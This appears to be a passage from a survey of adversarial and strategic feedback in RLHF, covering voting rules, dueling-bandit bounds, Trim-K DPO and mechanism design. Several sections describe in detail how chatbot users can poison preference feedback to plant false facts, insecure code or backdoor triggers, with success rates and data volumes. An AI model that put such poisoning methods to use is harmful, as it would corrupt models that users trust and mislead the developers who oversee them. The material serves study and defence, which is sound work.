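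Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested changes to the question itself. Participants compared paths taken by a vehicle in a simple computer game. Most learning algorithms assume that people make such choices by comparing the total reward in each path. Participants' choices moved slightly toward this rule when they were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", though only nine people saw each wording. Training people to apply the rule also made their choices follow it more closely, and the effect carried over to a second game. In the original game, however, a reward model trained on these more consistent choices led to comparatively poor behavior.

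## Users and attackers who submit false feedback

An attacker submits false feedback to produce a particular result, and can concentrate it where it will have the most effect. Researchers call this poisoning. An annotator who gives the same greeting 10 points and later 100 isn't aiming for a particular result. A better voting rule might get labelers who exaggerate their sincere preferences to report them accurately, but an attacker may have no sincere preference to report.

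Most studies of poisoning assume the attacker can edit the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether an ordinary user could use only prompts and a chatbot's rating buttons to change the model for everyone.

### What one user's votes changed

In one threat model, the attacker can write prompts and vote answers up or down, but the model writes all the answers. The training data mixes the attacker's votes with those of honest users. Researchers tried to make a model treat a fictional animal called a wag as real, repeat false financial news, and write code that skips a standard security check when it connects to a website.

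The experiments mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with Qwen 2.5-7B as a check on the results. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 examples (10%) in the standard training set, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, standing in for honest votes. Most of the training used KTO.

To find an upper limit on the attack's effect, Hillel and colleagues first gave the attacker direct access to the training data, which ordinary chatbot users don't have. By inserting ready-made false answers, the attacker got the model to choose the falsehood on 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeat it in 93% of answers to open questions.

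With only prompts and votes, the attack was weaker. The model chose the false statement about the wag on 51% or 65% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the attack's version, up from 5% beforehand. For the financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%, and for the insecure code it reached 53%. Each question had only two options, so guessing would produce a rate of about 50%. The results of 51% and 53% therefore show that the attack removed the model's preference for the right option, but not that it created a preference for the wrong one.

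Answers to open questions were harder to influence. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10–40% of them poisoned, the model still answered questions about the wag and the financial news much as it had before the attack. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. One person could easily cast 200 votes but would need great persistence or automation to cast 5,000.

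Insecure code was the exception. With just 200 poisoned examples, the model skipped the security check in 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the votes only had to make an existing habit more common, whereas a new fact has to displace what the model learned earlier. This is the most worrying of their results, because the code still runs and a programmer who copies it may never notice the missing check.

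The model's general ability barely changed, so a developer who looked only at benchmarks of that ability would see nothing wrong. On TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, the model scored 63.2% before training, 62.9% after the attack with direct data access, and near 60% after the attack by votes.

The paper describes the attack's effects under DPO as comparable to those under KTO, but the figures it reports for DPO are much lower, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The evidence that votes can inject false facts therefore comes mostly from KTO.

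### From small models to deployed chatbots

Hillel and colleagues queried GPT-5 and found that a user could get it to produce a chosen false statement in 43% of attempts, which would give an attacker a false response to vote for. They did not train any commercial model, so the test doesn't show what training on those votes would do.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, measured how poisoned preference data affected 22 models. They found that larger models were not always more resistant and that the effect of size differed between model families.

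Differences in training probably matter more. Hillel and colleagues trained their models directly on the votes. OpenAI mixed users' votes with other reward signals, so votes for a falsehood would have to outweigh those signals. Companies may also filter feedback before using it, and Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not evaluate such safeguards. The GPT-4o update shows that votes from the public have been used to train a widely used chatbot, but it is unknown whether a few hundred coordinated votes would still have an effect in a commercial pipeline. The researchers told the major providers about the attack.

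### Whether number or proportion matters

In the main experiments, one example in ten was poisoned, which would be a very large share for a service with millions of users. Hillel and colleagues therefore tested dilution by mixing 100 poisoned examples about the financial news with 10,000 honest ones. The attacker supplied about 1% of the data, but the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without an attack. They conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

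Other experiments don't settle whether an attack's strength depends on the share of poisoned examples or their number. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr used false preference labels to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model drop its safeguards. Fu and colleagues found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the strength of an attack. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO training in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned to make a trigger related to AI bring out negative opinions of AI. Attack success rose in both models tested, and the usual benchmark gain remained. When the size of the dataset is fixed, a larger share of poisoned examples also means a larger number, so experiments of this kind can't separate the two.

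Theory gives more weight to proportion. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who flips labels in an existing dataset to steer DPO toward a chosen target policy. (This is a different Yang from the one who studied lawyers' judgments.) They prove that the number of flips must be at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^{\dagger}\rVert}{2\beta}$$

Here g† measures how strongly all the honest pairs together would pull a model away from the attacker's target. One flip can cancel at most 2β of that pull. If β is 1 and the pull is 2,000, the attacker needs at least 1,000 flips. Twice as much honest data of the same kind would roughly double both the pull and the minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of new pairs an attacker must add also grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

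These results can be reconciled, because honest votes dilute false ones only if they bear on the same behavior. Ten thousand votes about recipes and holiday plans do almost nothing to counter a false claim about a wag, and the attacker may cast every vote on that topic. If an attacker instead tried to make a chatbot rude to everyone, honest votes on nearly every subject would counteract the false ones. The number of false votes is therefore the better guide to the risk of a narrow falsehood, while their proportion is the better guide to the risk of a change in general behavior.

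Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction while honest feedback mostly pushes in unrelated ones. But they tested dilution only up to 100 honest examples for each poisoned one. If an attacker cast 100 of a service's ten million votes, there would be about 100,000 honest votes for each false one.

### A corruption budget for online learning

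A developer can't know in advance which votes are false, but can ask how much damage a limited number of them could do. Theorists study this question using dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly offers two options, sees which one a person prefers and tries to offer better ones. The corruption budget C is the maximum number of comparisons an adversary can alter.

In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) consider a strong adversary that sees both options and the person's true choice in each of T rounds before deciding whether to reverse that choice. The true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as an answer's length or tone, and the learner has to estimate the weights. The learner's regret grows in each round by the amount that the two options fall short of the best one available.

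Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that would teach it the most. This sounds perverse, but those are also the comparisons in which a lie does the most damage. If the learner has already seen thousands of comparisons between long and short answers, one more changes little. Its first comparison between a formal and a casual answer could change a great deal. The algorithm computes an uncertainty u for each comparison, which is high if earlier comparisons say little about the difference between the two options, and sets the weight to

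$$w = \min\{1,\ \alpha/u\}$$

If α is 0.1, a comparison with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.2, and one with an uncertainty of 0.1 or less gets a weight of 1. One false comparison can then shift the estimate, measured on the same scale as the uncertainty, by at most its weight times its uncertainty (w × u), which never exceeds α.

Di and colleagues set α to √d/C, up to a factor for the steepness of the choice curve, where d is the number of features and C is the budget of false comparisons. All C false comparisons together can therefore shift the estimate by at most √d, which is about the size of the error that chance alone would cause. With 25 features and a budget of 50 false comparisons, α is 0.1 and the largest total shift is 50 × 0.1 = 5, or √25.

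The price is slower learning, because honest votes on unfamiliar comparisons also count for less. Apart from constants, logarithms and the steepness factor, the regret is at most

$$d\sqrt{T} + dC$$

The first term is the loss from ordinary learning, and the second is the loss from corruption. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, so 100 corrupted comparisons, or 1% of the total, add about as much loss as learning does without an adversary. Over a million rounds, the two terms are about equal at 1,000 corrupted comparisons, which is only 0.1% of the total. If the adversary kept corrupting 1% of comparisons, the corruption term would be ten times the learning term, and the average loss per round would never approach zero. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate for every kind of choice curve.

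The algorithm requires a value for C, which nobody knows, so the developer has to choose how many corruptions to tolerate. Choosing √T only about doubles the bound. If the true number is higher than the chosen one, the guarantee no longer holds and regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. But Di and colleagues cite a proof that an algorithm able to withstand many more than √T corruptions by an adversary this strong cannot also learn at nearly the best rate from honest feedback.

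The full bound divides both terms by the steepness factor κ, the lowest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. This matters for preference data because κ can be very small. In the Bradley–Terry model, which uses a logistic curve, the slope is 0.25 when two answers are equally good but only about 0.0025 when their rewards differ by 6. A second algorithm by Di and colleagues removes κ from the main learning term but not from the corruption term. If gaps as large as 6 occur, each corruption can then add about 400 times as much to the bound as it does in the simple formula, and far fewer than 100 corruptions would make the corruption term as large as the learning term.

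### Unstable preferences and improving raters

A corruption budget assumes that most votes reflect one stable set of preferences. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) drops that assumption and lets the chance that one item beats another change arbitrarily from round to round. It scores each item by its average win rate against the others (the Borda score) and compares the learner with the item that scores best over all rounds.

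With m items and T rounds, the lowest achievable regret is of order m^(1/3) T^(2/3). For ten items and 10,000 rounds, that is about 1,000, ignoring constants. A learner that saw a numerical reward for each item it chose could keep regret near √(mT), or about 316. Regret is higher with comparisons because the best item may stand out only when compared with poor ones, so the learner has to keep offering poor items to identify it. Saha and colleagues measure regret differently from Di and colleagues, so their results are not directly comparable.

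Low regret in this setting does not protect against fraud, because regret is measured against the best item according to the preferences in the feedback, whoever supplied them. If attackers cast all the votes, a learner with low regret gives them what they voted for. This setting better describes changing tastes, such as shifts in which films people want to watch.

*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) examines a more hopeful case, in which people make systematic mistakes but improve with experience. The error in round t shifts the apparent gap between two options by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where a smaller ρ means faster improvement. The best possible regret is of order d·max(√T, T^ρ).

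If ρ is 0.5, the largest possible error in round 10,000 is a hundredth of its initial size, and the mistakes do not change the order of the regret. If ρ is 0.75, the error is still a tenth of its initial size, and the regret rises from about 100d to 1,000d. This rate matches the one earlier work found for an adversary with the same total budget who could act at any time. Cheng and colleagues take this as a hint that well-meaning raters who improve over time may be no easier to learn from than malicious ones. They do not draw a firm conclusion because their setting, unlike that of the earlier work, has a continuous range of options and a curved utility function.

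### Removing the pairs where a flip would do most harm

Many developers train on a fixed dataset and can't choose the next comparison. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes Trim-K Robust-DPO for this case. The method limits the harm an attacker can do by flipping any K labels, without trying to identify which ones were flipped.

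The method relies on the fact that flipping a label changes its push on the model by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The size of a label's push equals the probability that the model gives to the opposite choice, so the sizes of the pushes from a label and its reverse add up to 1. Because the two pushes point in opposite directions, a flip changes the push by that total.

Yang and colleagues assume a log-linear policy, in which an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. In such a policy, the effect of a flip on a training step has the size

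$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x_i,y_w)-\psi(x_i,y_l)\rVert$$

where ψ lists the features of an answer. The developer can compute this score for every pair before training. It is high when the two answers are very different, as with the long and short necklace answers, and close to zero when they are nearly identical. Swapping the winner and loser leaves the score unchanged, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping it.

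Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Compared with training on clean data, the error in each training step of Trim-K is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{honest pairs lost}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{flips that remain}}$$

N is the number of pairs, $s_{(j)}$ is the j-th highest score, and δ is the highest score left after trimming. The first term accounts for the information lost by removing pairs. The second accounts for an attacker who anticipated the trimming and flipped only pairs that would survive it.

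With 10,000 pairs, a K of 1,000, an average score of 1.5 among the removed pairs and a highest remaining score of 1, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 0.11, for a total of 0.36. Without any defense, an attacker who flipped the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs could cause an error of at most 1,500/10,000, or 0.15. Whatever the numbers, this formula gives a weaker guarantee for Trim-K than the same reasoning gives for plain DPO. But the first term is only an upper bound. If the removed pairs would have taught the model much the same as the others, the actual loss from removing them is close to zero, and the total is about 0.11, which is below 0.15. Trim-K therefore helps only when the high-scoring pairs are both attractive to an attacker and fairly redundant.

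### Trim-K under four kinds of labels

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. In the attacks they flipped 48,000 labels, or 30%, which they describe as a severe stress test and not an estimate of real-world conditions. Some versions of DPO and Trim-K had a penalty that pulled the policy toward the reference policy. The table shows the KL divergence between each trained policy and the policy that plain DPO learns from clean data, so lower is better. The table includes robust DPO, which corrects for random flips, and the Wasserstein form of distributionally robust DPO.

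| Method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Wasserstein DPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that it removes. The remaining 0.018 is the cost of losing those pairs, and Trim-K paid the same cost on clean data when the researchers wrongly told it to expect 48,000 flips. (The zeros in the first column come from methods that knew there was no attack.)

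The targeted attack flipped pairs to push the model toward a particular policy. Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. This lowered the share of false labels from 30% to about 25%, but Trim-K also removed nearly 28,000 honest pairs, and the result was worse than with no defense. Adding the penalty reduced the divergence to 0.118. Most of that improvement came from the penalty, since DPO with the penalty alone reached 0.130.

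Robust DPO had the best result under random flips and by far the worst under the targeted attack, because its correction cancels only independent errors and an attacker's errors aren't independent. The Wasserstein method did best against the targeted attack, but its divergence was about 0.1 in every column, including the one without flips. One likely reason is that it learns relatively little from any labels, true or false.

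Using no defense may be better when attackers control only a small share of the data. In smaller experiments on three datasets, Trim-K with the penalty did better than plain DPO when the targeted attack flipped 20% or 30% of labels. At 5% it did worse on all three, because the bias from the defense outweighed the harm from the attack. On the Stanford data, the divergence at 5% was 0.030 with the defense and 0.015 without it.

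In these experiments, a small existing model turned each answer into 384 fixed numbers, and training adjusted only the weights on those numbers, so none of the experiments trained a language model. When a full language model is trained, the numbers that represent an answer change, so the effect of flipping a label changes too, and a score computed in advance can become outdated. Yang and colleagues made a first attempt at this problem with a network of eight hidden units. With 30% of labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty had a divergence of 0.115, compared with 0.213 for plain DPO. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered Trim-K's divergence to 0.106. The theorems do not cover representations that change during training. They also assume that the attacker flips labels on existing pairs, whereas a malicious chatbot user adds new conversations to the data.

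### Limiting what any one user can do

Services that train on votes can use simpler defenses, although Hillel and colleagues did not test any. The most obvious is to cap the number of votes counted from each account in each round of training. With a cap of five, an attacker who needs 200 votes in one round needs 40 accounts. The cap works only as well as the service can detect fake accounts, and it discards some feedback from honest people who use the chatbot heavily.

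If the number of false votes matters more than their share, using less feedback is also a defense. A service that trains on a random 1% of its votes would include, on average, two of an attacker's 200 false votes. If it collected ten million votes, it would still have 100,000 to learn from. The attacker would have to cast about 20,000 false votes to get 200 into training.

Screening can catch suspicious feedback regardless of how much of it there is. A service could set aside votes on answers whose claims came from the user's own prompt, bursts of votes on nearly identical conversations, and votes for new factual claims that only one account has endorsed. Requiring several unrelated users to agree would block a lone attacker, but it would stop the model from learning about subjects that few people ask about. Filters based on a model's judgment have limits too, as Williams and colleagues found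 with their booking chatbot.

Independent checks work best where a program can do them. A security scanner would detect the missing check in the code from Hillel and colleagues' attack, and the service could then reject such code as a good example however many upvotes it had. For factual claims, a service can let votes influence tone and helpfulness but get its evidence about truth from elsewhere.

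Testing before release is harder, because the developer doesn't know what the attacker wanted and scores on general benchmarks may not change. The developer can ask the old and new models about the topics in the latest feedback and investigate the largest differences in their answers. This could reveal a false claim about a wag, but it would probably miss a backdoor that stays inactive until a trigger appears. Blocking known triggers may not be enough either, since Fu and colleagues found that poisoning can also take effect with triggers that were not in the poisoned data.

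## Labelers who misreport to steer the result

Labelers may exaggerate their genuine preferences to get more than their share of influence over the finished model. Whether that works depends on how the developer combines their reports.

Suppose three labelers each name an ideal value for one setting, such as how formal a chatbot should be, and their ideals are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the developer takes the average, honest reports give 0.4. The third labeler can report 1.2 instead, which gives (0.2 + 0.4 + 1.2)/3 = 0.6, their ideal. If the developer takes the median, reporting 1.2 changes nothing, because the middle value is still 0.4. The third labeler can move the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which makes the result worse for them. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, explain that people who each want an estimate to land as close as possible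 to their own value can manipulate the mean but not the median.

Even if reports were limited to between 0 and 1, the third labeler could pull the average to 0.53. If everyone exaggerates, the first labeler reports 0, the third reports 1, and the second has to report 0.2 to bring the average back to 0.4. The result is the same as the median, but all three labelers have misreported.

### When honesty is the best strategy

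Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, bring this problem to RLHF. Each of k labelers judges n fixed pairs of answers. Labeler i has a personal reward, which is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer, and wants the finished policy to score well on it. Write $J_i$ for that score, $D_i^*$ for the labeler's honest choices, $\tilde D_i$ for choices made as if the labeler had different weights, and $D_{-i}$ for everyone else's choices. A training rule that turns choices into a policy π is strategyproof if

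$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big]$$

for every labeler and every misreport, whatever the other labelers submit. The rule is ε-strategyproof if a lie can gain a labeler at most ε. (This ε is not a flip rate.)

Labelers who can only choose between A and B exaggerate their preference by choosing their favorite more consistently. Someone who would honestly choose A 73% of the time can choose it 95% of the time, which makes a reward gap of 1 look like a gap of 3.

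### What one dishonest labeler can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for learning from labelers with different tastes are not strategyproof. Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates each labeler's reward and maximizes a cautious estimate of the average. MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the reward of whoever is worst off.

The example for the first method has two labelers and two features, which could be detail and warmth. The first labeler values only detail, and the second values only warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each feature, while answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If both labelers report honestly, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75, and the first labeler gets 0.5. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's reported total falls to 0.5, so B wins and the first labeler gets 0.75. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if the second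 labeler values both features equally.

The damage can be much larger. Suppose ten honest labelers value answer A at 0.1 each and answer B at 0, while an eleventh values B at 0.01 and A at 0. B also has a feature that nobody cares about. The eleventh labeler can pretend to care strongly about that feature, and so claim to value B slightly more than the other ten together value A. B then wins, and the total true value to all eleven labelers falls from 1 to 0.01.

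Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a single strategic labeler can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad, but their proof covers only Pessimistic Social Welfare. The proof also assumes that the liar is allowed to report a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. The lie would fail if the ten honest labelers' preferences were already as strong as the method allows anyone to report.

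Ordinary RLHF pools all the votes without tracking who cast them. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that this pooling becomes strategyproof as the randomness in people's choices disappears, provided the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. In that limit, the model in effect answers each question as a randomly chosen labeler would, so a labeler who votes for the answer they like less only makes that answer more common.

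Real choices are partly random, so a labeler can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than they honestly would. For example, a labeler who would honestly pick A 73% of the time can pick it every time. With 40 equally active labelers, one labeler doing this moves the pooled vote by less than one percentage point.

A bigger gap in the guarantee is that it assumes the model's answers vary roughly as the labelers' votes do. A policy trained with a weak KL penalty almost always gives the highest-scoring answer, so labelers can gain by voting tactically. In the example of the programmers and beginners who wanted help with a bug, the explained code had the highest average win rate (the Borda count), at 70%. If just over a third of the experienced programmers falsely voted for the tutorial over the explained code, the explained code's win rate would drop below 60%, and their real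 favorite, the code alone, would come first.

### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof RLHF method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best policy's average labeler utility in the worst case. If the highest possible utility is 1, the expected shortfall can reach (k − 1)/k, or 0.9 with ten labelers. More data does not help, because the loss comes from the labelers' incentives.

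The proof turns training into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, a deterministic, strategyproof voting rule that can elect at least three options must always follow one fixed voter. Suppose that voter values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while nine others value A at 0 and B at 1. The rule chooses A, which has a total value of 1, over B, which has a total value of 9.99.

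Choosing the dictator by lottery fixes this example but not every one. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite answer, which they value at 1. They all value the same compromise at 0.99 and the other answers at almost nothing. The compromise would give a total of 9.9, but any labeler chosen as dictator would pick their own favorite, giving a total of about 1.

These are worst-case results, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that more is possible under stronger assumptions. In their model, every decision is between two answers, and a labeler's total welfare is the sum of their welfare from each decision. Voting separately on each decision is then strategyproof, and so is choosing a labeler at random as dictator. A single model can reproduce the average effect of that random choice.

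Votes still don't record how much people care. Suppose 90 people each prefer A by 0.1, and 10 people each prefer B by 1. B is better overall, by 10 to 9, but a random dictator chooses A 90% of the time, which is worse on average than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship's worst-case loss has no limit relative to the best achievable welfare.

They then fitted preferences to people's choices in four datasets, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. A random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare, because small groups with intense preferences did not face large majorities with weak ones. Some of the 2,387 annotators of chatbot answers were worse off than under random choices, but this also happened under ordinary RLHF and under the policy with the highest total welfare. The study measured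 how much welfare honest aggregation would lose and did not test whether anyone would lie.

### A median of separate estimates

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, applies the median to reward weights. It first computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) for each labeler, which is the set of weights that makes that labeler's choices most probable, and puts a margin of error around it. For every combination of weights within these margins, it then takes each feature's median weight across labelers. Finally, it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case average reward across those medians.

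The table shows a small example, with a margin of 0.1 for detail and 0.2 for warmth.

| Feature | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Labeler 3 | Median | Possible medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Warmth | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |

Suppose the policy can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1. Every possible median for detail is positive, so the method sets detail to 1. Warmth might help or hurt, so the cautious choice is 0. More comparisons that differ in warmth would shrink the margin, and the method could then choose a nonzero value for warmth.

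These numbers are weights, while the numbers in the formality example were ideal points. A labeler with any positive weight on detail wants as much of it as possible, so only the sign of the median matters. The rule therefore amounts to a majority vote on each feature, and Labeler 3 gains nothing by claiming a weight of 1.2.

With exact knowledge of the reported weights, the method is exactly strategyproof. With estimates, the gain from lying is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

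$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where c is a constant and κᵢ measures how poorly labeler i's pairs cover the answers that any possible policy might give. Guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset usually require coverage only of the best policy's answers. Here a lie could steer training toward almost any policy, so the data has to cover them all.

If the labelers are honest, the policy's shortfall is at most

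$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy's answers only. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but inflates the second. With 25 features and 100 labelers, and ignoring constants, coverage and logarithms, the first term is 0.5. With 10,000 comparisons per labeler, the second is 5. Bringing it down to 0.5 takes a million comparisons from each labeler. The constant can also be large because, like Di and colleagues' bound, it is divided by the lowest slope of the choice curve. These are upper bounds, and the method might do far better in practice, but they do not show that it would work with a realistic amount of data.

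The first term has a more basic problem, which is that it relies on the median of the labelers' weights approaching their average as more labelers join. The paper's first version, from March 2025, states this for a broad class of distributions, but it is true only when the population's median and average are equal, as they are in a symmetric distribution. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of 0.5 and 40% give it −1, the median is 0.5 and the average is −0.1. The method then supplies as much of the feature as it can, although less would be better on average, and adding labelers will not change that. The first version contains no experiments.

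### Why the median protects less with many features

The guarantee against lying assumes that the policy can set each feature independently. Suppose instead that it has to choose between a detailed answer, with one unit of detail and no warmth, and a warm answer, with one unit of warmth and no detail.

| Labeler | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Detailed |
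| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Warm |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Detailed |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.4 | Warm |

The warm answer wins under the median weights. If labeler 1 reports a weight of 0 on warmth, the median for warmth falls to 0.1 and the detailed answer, which labeler 1 prefers, wins instead. Such trade-offs are common in real answers, since adding detail usually makes an answer longer.

The outcome also depends on how the developer describes the answers. The three labelers' margins for the detailed answer over the warm one are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.1. A developer who took the median of these margins, 0.1, would choose the detailed answer from the same honest reports. As with Trim-K, the guarantee is only approximate when training changes the features.

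When data is limited, a labeler also has an incentive to exaggerate a weak preference so that estimation error doesn't reverse its sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because a labeler's best strategies never reverse a sign and a stronger signal only makes the right sign easier to detect.

Strategyproofness prevents a labeler from gaining by lying alone, but labelers may still gain by lying together. Suppose the weights on two features are 3 and −1 for the first labeler, −1 and 3 for the second, and −1 and −1 for the third. A majority opposes each feature, so the policy sets both to −1, and the first two labelers each get −2. If those two agree to report that they support each other's favorite feature, the policy sets both features to 1 and they each get 2. This raises the total for all three labelers from −2 to 2. If the third labeler's weights were both −5,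 the same agreement would lower the total from 6 to −6.

### Charging for influence

Another approach lets participants report whatever they like but charges them for the effect on others. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2024) as one of the groups applying such payment rules to training on several people's preferences. Many of these rules extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, in which each participant pays the amount by which taking part reduces the total benefit to everyone else.

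In the example with detail and warmth, the second labeler would get 0.5 from answer A if the first labeler did not take part. If the first labeler reports honestly, A still wins and the first labeler pays nothing. If the first labeler lies and B wins, the second labeler's value falls from 0.5 to 0, so the first labeler pays 0.5. The first labeler's net gain from lying is then 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, less than the 0.5 from reporting honestly.

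This assumes that participants can put a price on the model's behavior and are willing to pay it. That might suit companies that train a shared model, but hired labelers expect to be paid for their work. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many cases. The mechanism is also open to collusion. If two people each exaggerate enough to decide the outcome alone, removing either one doesn't change the outcome, so neither pays.

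Developers could train a neural network to set the payments, as researchers have done for complicated auctions. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that such rules can seem to make lying unprofitable during training, then fail when someone searches harder for a profitable lie. Training usually involves searching for the best lie by trial and error, and a weak search can miss lies that a clever bidder would find.

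### Trusting labelers who have been right before

Hao and Duan (2024) reward labelers with influence instead of money. As Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it, their method collects feedback over many rounds, combines it in a weighted average and shifts weight toward the labeler who proves most accurate. In a simple version, three labelers start with equal weight and each error halves a labeler's weight. A labeler who makes three errors while the other two make none sees their share fall from a third to a seventeenth.

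The threat of losing influence works only on people who expect to keep labeling and care about their later influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that Hao and Duan assume that labelers want to change the estimated preference, while people in practice are more likely to care about what the finished model does.

Measuring accuracy also requires something to compare a labeler's answers with. Outcomes can provide that for forecasts or for factual questions such as whether a television has 8K. On matters of taste, a labeler who sincerely disagrees with the majority may look inaccurate and lose influence. A manipulator could also answer honestly for months, then use the trust they gained to lie about the one topic that matters to them. If the method judges accuracy by agreement, a group that tells the same lie could look accurate too.

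### Paying for honest reports without an answer key

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays a rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's, so no one has to know whether the answer really was good. Suppose an honest second rater calls an answer good 80% of the time when the first rater finds it good, and 30% of the time when the first finds it bad. The developer converts the first rater's report of "good" into an 80% forecast that the second will say "good", and a report of "bad" into a 30% forecast, then scores the forecast with the Brier score. A rater who liked the answer has an expected penalty of 0.16 for reporting "good" and 0.41 for reporting "bad".

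The calculation holds only if the other rater is honest. If everyone agrees to say "good" every time, the 80% forecast is always scored against a "good", and the penalty is just 0.04. Collusion scores better than honesty and takes no effort. The developer must also know the 80% and 30% figures in advance.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, does not require known probabilities. It asks people which answer they prefer and what share of people will prefer each one, then rewards choices that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 40% choose B and the typical prediction was 30%, each vote for B earns ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, while each vote for A earns ln(0.6/0.7), or −0.15. A second reward encourages accurate predictions. People who hold an opinion tend to take it as evidence that others share it, so they expect the group to underestimate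 how common it is. Reporting their true opinion therefore gives them the highest expected reward. The theory assumes many respondents who reason from the same starting beliefs, and like peer prediction, the method does not prevent a group from coordinating its answers.

Both schemes are built for raters who care about their pay, not the model. Someone who wants the model to favor a political party will accept the penalty if the influence is worth more to them. Raising the stakes would deter more of these people but also make collusion more profitable.

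### Finding users who don't read the answers

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Such users know what they wanted, but nobody pays them or checks their work. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with models of different strength. An attentive user should pick the stronger model's answer more often than someone who clicks at random. They assume that

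$$P(\text{user } j \text{ picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac12 + \eta_j\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big)$$

where μ is the rate at which attentive people pick the stronger model and ηⱼ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin-tossing to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.98, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in about 49 of 50 comparisons and a careless one in about 25. If the two models are equally good, attentive and careless users look the same.

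A user's choices alone aren't enough to determine both attentiveness and μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 with μ at 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is the same for all users and that the developer knows it. The developer could estimate μ from a few dozen comparisons by trusted experts.

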